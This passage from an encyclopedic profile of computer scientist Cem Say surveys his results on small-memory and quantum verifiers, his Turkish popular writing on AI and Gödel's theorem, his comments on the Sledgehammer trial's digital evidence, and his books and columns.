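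Checking palindromes (strings that read the same backwards) is one such problem. Gezer and Say found no suitable automaton for the route problem and conjectured that linear time doesn't cover all of NL. They left open whether small strong error is possible throughout NL.

### From NL to P

Adding a second prover extends the method beyond NL. In a debate, one prover argues for "yes" and the other, the refuter, argues for "no", and the verifier reads what they write. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) adapted the head-checking technique to debates. It was the forerunner of a 2015 article by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz.

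A finite-state verifier that uses a constant number of coin tosses can check debates for exactly the problems in P if both sides see everything. The verifier follows a multihead automaton in which the prover chooses some moves and the refuter chooses others. If the prover sees none of the refuter's messages, the verifier can check debates for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with polynomial memory. If the prover sees only some of them, the class is EXPTIME, the problems solvable in exponential time.

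These verifiers had the same problem with endless runs. Gezer (2026) solved it for P in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, in research that began with a suggestion by Say. The refuter can see when the prover has misreported a head, and may then concede the round. The verifier rejects if it was following that head; otherwise it starts the next round, so the false reading can't cause an endless run and repetition works again. This depends on the refuter playing properly, since a bad prover and a bad refuter can together still keep the verifier running forever.

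Gezer and Say (2023), in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, showed that a finite-state verifier with a single prover can verify every language in P in polynomial time, using a constant number of private coin tosses and polynomially many public ones. In most rounds, the verifier follows none of the simulated machine's heads and trusts the prover's reports of what they read. It uses its own head as a timer, moving it at random along the input and rejecting if this walk ends before the simulated run does. This makes it hard for a prover to trap the verifier in an endless run. In the remaining rounds, the verifier follows a randomly chosen head, as before, to catch false reports.

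With the earlier theorems, this gives a neat scale for finite-state verifiers:

| Coins | Problems the verifier can check |
|---|---|
| Constant number, all public | Regular problems |
| Constant number, all private | NL |
| Constant number private, polynomially many public | P |

In the last row, the verifier must finish in expected polynomial time, apart from an arbitrarily small probability that it never stops. None of the three results depends on an unproved assumption. It is still unknown whether finite-state verifiers can verify every language in P if they must stop with probability 1, even with unlimited private coins.

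### Recent quantum results

Say's work on heads led him back to quantum machines. A "proof of quantumness" is a test used by an ordinary computer to check whether another device is quantum. One such test has the device factor a large number, but it relies on the unproved belief that no fast classical method exists. Say and Gezer devised the first test that doesn't depend on an unproved belief of this kind. It assumes instead that both machines' memory grows more slowly than log log *n*, which is only about 4.3 for an input of a million symbols.

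At this size, quantum machines have a proven advantage over classical ones. A quantum automaton can decide in polynomial time whether a string contains equally many a's and b's, which a classical machine can't do. The verifier is also too weak to decide this alone, so it checks a proof supplied by a two-headed automaton. The automaton's first head moves right across the string and then back. The second head moves one step right for each a the first head reads on the way out, and one step left for each b it reads on the way back. The counts are equal if the second head ends where it started.

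The first head's path doesn't depend on what the second head reads. The verifier usually follows the first head and checks the device's reports about it. Occasionally it accepts those reports without checking them and follows the second head. A classical device could send such a proof just as easily, but it would have difficulty determining which answer is true within the time allowed.

Say and Gezer prove that every classical device does markedly worse than the quantum one on infinitely many inputs, but which inputs those are depends on the device. The guarantee doesn't apply to any fixed list of test strings, since a classical device could have the answers to a finite list built in. It also depends on the time limit, because a slow classical machine could find the answer using Freivalds's exponential-time method. *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (Malavolta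 and Mour, 2025) also assumes a limit on the device's memory but none on its running time.

Say's two single-author papers of 2025 also deal with small-memory quantum machines. In the one on time hierarchies, Say proved that such machines can solve more problems when given more time, at infinitely many levels of running time. Recognising palindromes takes a small-memory quantum machine exponential time. Say lengthened each palindrome with padding that a quantum automaton can check quickly. One layer turns 10 letters into 111 symbols, and a second turns those into 12,433. Each layer roughly squares the length, so the time needed, as a function of the total input length *n*, falls from exponential in *n* to exponential in √*n*, then in the fourth root of *n*, and so on. No quantum machine with less than logarithmic memory can solve the problem at one level in the time allowed at the next level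 down.

The same paper settled an open question about the quantum advantage. The a's-and-b's problem separates quantum from classical automata only when running time is limited. Say constructed a problem that a quantum automaton can solve in polynomial time but that no classical machine with memory below log log *n* can solve, however long it runs. Neither this result nor the hierarchy depends on an unproved assumption.

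*Short and useful quantum proofs for sublogarithmic-space verifiers* (Say, 2025) considers proofs that are quantum states, which the verifier receives one qubit at a time. The class QMA contains the problems whose "yes" answers a quantum computer can check in polynomial time with such a proof. Say took the hardest problems in QMA and padded them with the binary numbers 0, 1, 10, 11 and so on. A machine can check this pattern with very little memory by comparing neighbouring numbers digit by digit. Because the original problem is now a tiny part of the input, a verifier with less than logarithmic memory can check its proof, and the proof is much shorter than the input.

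Say showed that neither a quantum computer working without a proof nor a classical verifier can solve these padded problems in polynomial time, assuming that the hardest problems in QMA can't be solved by either machine in less than exponential time. Say believes most experts accept this hypothesis, but proving it would be a major breakthrough, since it would also separate complexity classes that nobody has yet separated.

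## Writing and speaking about AI in Turkish

Say has written about computers for the Turkish public since the early 1990s, long before his first popular book. The earliest general-audience piece on his CV is a one-page article in the magazine *Çağrı*, "Sen de mi şair oldun ey bilgisayar?" ("Have you too become a poet, O computer?"), published in 1993, a year before his Turkish ELIZA. The title plays on *Sen de mi Brütüs?*, the Turkish for "Et tu, Brute?"

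### Essays before the books

In 1998 Say published an eight-page essay, "Akla doğru" ("Towards the mind"), in *Cogito*, a journal of ideas. In 2005 he explained Gödel's incompleteness theorem in the popular mathematics magazine *Matematik Dünyası*, and in 2006 he wrote the entry on qualitative simulation, his old research subject, for a Turkish encyclopedia of computing.

Three more essays followed in 2012. "Yapay zeka, doğal zeka ve özgürlük" ("Artificial intelligence, natural intelligence and freedom") came out in the magazine *Bilim ve Ütopya*. The other two are in *Bilgisayar ve Beyin* ("Computer and Brain"), a volume that grew out of a series of meetings on the brain as an information-processing machine. One is about languages, unsolvable problems and infinity, and the other is about AI and Gödel's theorem.

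### Gödel's theorem through computer programs

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. His proof is hard for beginners. Say's 2005 article reaches the same result through Alan Turing's later theorem about programs, according to *proof of godels incompleteness theorem* (2008), a reader's free English translation. The translator acknowledges making some modifications, so the wording may not always be Say's.

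The translation starts by defining a program as a finite sequence of commands for a specific job. "Write 'Hello' to sheet A" is a complete program. Running a program means following its commands, so a person with paper can do it without a computer.

Turing's theorem is about the halting problem, which Yılmaz and Say also used in their work on qualitative simulators. The standard proof starts by supposing that a program H can always correctly determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. One can then easily write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's output is "it stops" and stopping if the output is "it runs forever".

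When D runs on its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it stops, and stops if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Gödel's result follows in one more step. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements, and for every program it can prove either "this program stops" or "this program never stops". A computer can check a proof line by line, so it could go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the question for a given program. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there must be some program for which the system can prove neither statement.

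That program must in fact run forever. If it stopped, a record of its run would be a proof that it stops, and any reasonably strong system can reproduce such a record. So "this program never stops" is true, and the system can't prove it. The statement can also be translated into one about whole numbers, which makes it a gap in arithmetic and not just in the theory of programs. (Gödel's own proof needs a weaker assumption than that everything the system proves is true.)

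### What the theorem implies about machine minds

Some philosophers and scientists have used Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer can never match the human mind. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas made the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Gelgi (2003) presented it in Turkish in *Gödel Teoreminin Yapay Zeka Üzerine Etkileri* ("The effects of Gödel's theorem on artificial intelligence"), nine years before Say's essay on the same subject. According to Gelgi, Penrose holds that for every AI system there is a statement that the system can't prove, but whose truth the human mind can somehow see directly. Penrose concludes that there is more to human thought than computation.

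In terms of programs, the argument starts from the assumption that everything a mathematician could ever prove is the output of some program F. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true statement that F can't prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. Since F can't do this, it doesn't fully describe the mathematician.

The weak point is the word "see". Gödel's reasoning shows that the statement is true *if F is consistent*, and F can generally prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Knowing this is plausible for a short list of axioms, but a program that captured a whole human mind would be enormous, and nobody could be expected to recognise it as their own, let alone check it for contradictions. Human mathematicians also make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves,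 and the theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems.

A machine can also do what the mathematician does. If somebody adds the assumption "F is consistent" to F, the enlarged system proves the missing statement. The enlarged system has a new gap, but the mathematician may have one too. Turing similarly argued in 1950 that people had shown that every particular machine has limits of this kind, but had only asserted that the human intellect has none.

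Penrose answers many objections at length in the 1994 book. But his argument works only if human mathematical insight is reliable in a way that no program could be, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe that it is. The title of Say's essay, "Yapay zeka ve Gödel teoremi", doesn't show which side he took.

### Forged digital evidence

According to his online encyclopedia entry, Say is also known for defending people he considers wrongly accused on the basis of forged digital evidence. The entry's one example is a news report about an article he wrote in memory of Özden Örnek, a former commander of the Turkish Navy. According to its headline, Say wrote about the "lie" of the "coup diaries". The magazine *Nokta* had published these diaries in 2007 as Örnek's own record of senior officers' plans to overthrow the government. Örnek denied writing them, while *Nokta*'s editor, Alper Görmüş,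 stood by the story.

Örnek was later a defendant in the Sledgehammer (*Balyoz*) trial, in which prosecutors accused hundreds of officers of planning a coup in 2003. Much of the case rested on CDs of documents that appeared to date from that year. In 2012 the court convicted more than 300 people and sentenced Örnek to 20 years in prison.

The defence's best technical argument was about anachronisms. The date on a file proves little, because a computer takes it from its own clock, which anyone can set back. The contents are stronger evidence. Some of the documents dated 2003 contained traces of Microsoft Office 2007, including references to its new default font, Calibri, so nobody could have saved them in their present form in 2003.

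In 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, partly because of how the judges had handled the digital evidence. All 236 defendants were acquitted at a retrial in March 2015.

The encyclopedia entry doesn't specifically connect Say with the Sledgehammer files or give his technical argument about the diaries. The acquittals don't settle who wrote the diaries, which were a separate set of documents.

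### The popular books

Say's first popular science book, *50 Soruda Yapay Zekâ* ("AI in 50 Questions"), came out in 2018. According to *New World, New Net*, a Boğaziçi University notice about his second book, the first book covers the centuries-old goal of building a "thinking machine" and scientists' work on it since the invention of the computer. In *Artificial Intelligence in 50 Questions*, a short, enthusiastic blog review from 2023, Şen recommends the book to readers who know nothing about the subject. She describes it as a history of computer science from A to Z, with examples and scientists' life stories, and says it reminded her how much philosophy, logic and mathematics matter.

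The second book, *Yeni Dünya, Yeni Ağ* ("New World, New Net"), appeared in May 2020. It is about information, and AI is only one of its many topics. Say was finishing it as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and said his goal was for it to "make more people love science as I do".

It begins with how a puzzle in physics about what matter is made of led to the ideas of parallel worlds and of information as a measurable quantity. Boğaziçi University calls this the "discovery" of parallel worlds, which is too strong, because they belong to one interpretation of quantum mechanics that physicists still disagree about.

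The book then turns to the lives of Turing and Claude Shannon. In 1948, Shannon, an American mathematician, worked out how to measure information. In his theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and the throw of an eight-sided die carries three. The less likely a message is, the more information it carries, regardless of its meaning.

One chapter covers the billions of years in which atoms became organised into beings with "souls", and those beings into states, which have no souls. The internet comes next, connecting people in a way that doesn't fit well with how states work. Say discusses the mathematics behind the conflict between an individual internet user and the "powers that be", including quantum computing. Cryptography, one of the book's subjects, is relevant because encryption lets individuals keep secrets from governments,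 and a large enough quantum computer could break some of the most widely used kinds.

Later topics include trade, money and cryptocurrencies. Say also describes cancer as a "coding error" in the programs that run in our cells, and discusses AI in medicine and the dream of becoming immortal by copying one's mind to a computer. He ends the book by looking at the future and arguing for optimism.

*En Hakiki Mürşit* ("The Truest Guide") followed in 2021. The title comes from a saying of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish Republic, that the truest guide in life is science. Say had already used the phrase when writing about the pandemic in the previous book. He also writes on his CV that he is proud to have helped edit and publish Atatürk's *Geometri*. Atatürk wrote this short book in the 1930s to replace Ottoman terms with Turkish ones, such as *üçgen* for "triangle" instead of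 the Arabic-derived *müselles*.

### A textbook for schools

Say wrote *Yapay Zekâya Giriş* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence") with Sedat Yalçın and Bahadır Yıldız, two teachers at Hisar Schools. The schools' educational foundation published it in 2023. Boğaziçi University says the book is for anyone with a high-school education who is interested in AI. It relates the concepts of AI to the human mind and teaches the mathematical and biological ideas behind three families of techniques, so that students can apply them.

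State space search treats a problem as a set of situations connected by possible moves. In the sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and the program looks for a series of moves that leads to the target arrangement. A computer can easily search the 181,440 arrangements reachable from any starting position. Chess has far too many positions for this, so a chess program must judge which moves are worth following.

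In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead of rules, and the program adjusts its own numbers until its answers fit the examples. Evolutionary programming, which borrows from biology, starts with many candidate solutions, keeps those that work best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process.

The book's applications include data science and natural language processing. Today's language models come from machine learning, but search and evolution are still worth teaching because they show students that a program can solve a problem without having seen examples of the answer.

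### Columns, talks and lectures

Say writes a weekly science column for *Oksijen* and has written for the popular science magazine *Herkese Bilim Teknoloji* ("Science and Technology for Everyone"). According to his encyclopedia entry, he has given several TEDx talks in Turkey on AI and robots, often comments on science on national television, and posts daily on Twitter (now X) about science and politics.

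He also gave the first of Boğaziçi University's "Open Lectures". The university's undated notice links to a news item about AI that writes poems and plays football, so the subject of his 1993 article, the computer as poet, seems to have come up again.

### His views on AI

The best evidence of how Say thinks about minds and machines comes from his 2020 book. According to Boğaziçi University's summary, we can't understand "understanding" without viewing humans as entities that process information. This view is hard to reconcile with Penrose's claim that human thought goes beyond computation. It also suggests that a machine could understand things if it processed information in the right way, but the summary doesn't attribute that conclusion to Say. Such a machine wouldn't necessarily be conscious, since a system might process information without feeling anything.

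The summary doesn't include the reasons for the optimism at the end of the book, so it's unclear whether AI is among them. Say wrote the book two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't be taken as his opinion of today's language models. He declared that he used ChatGPT and Gemini for feedback on a 2026 paper. This suggests that he finds them helpful for critiquing technical drafts, but he didn't rate their abilities there.

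Neither Say's CV nor the university's notices include his views on machine consciousness, jobs, how schools should handle AI, or the dangers and regulation of advanced AI. They also contain no forecast of his to compare with what AI can do in December 2026. As a weekly columnist, he has probably written about at least some of these questions, but the titles of his books and essays don't show what his views are.
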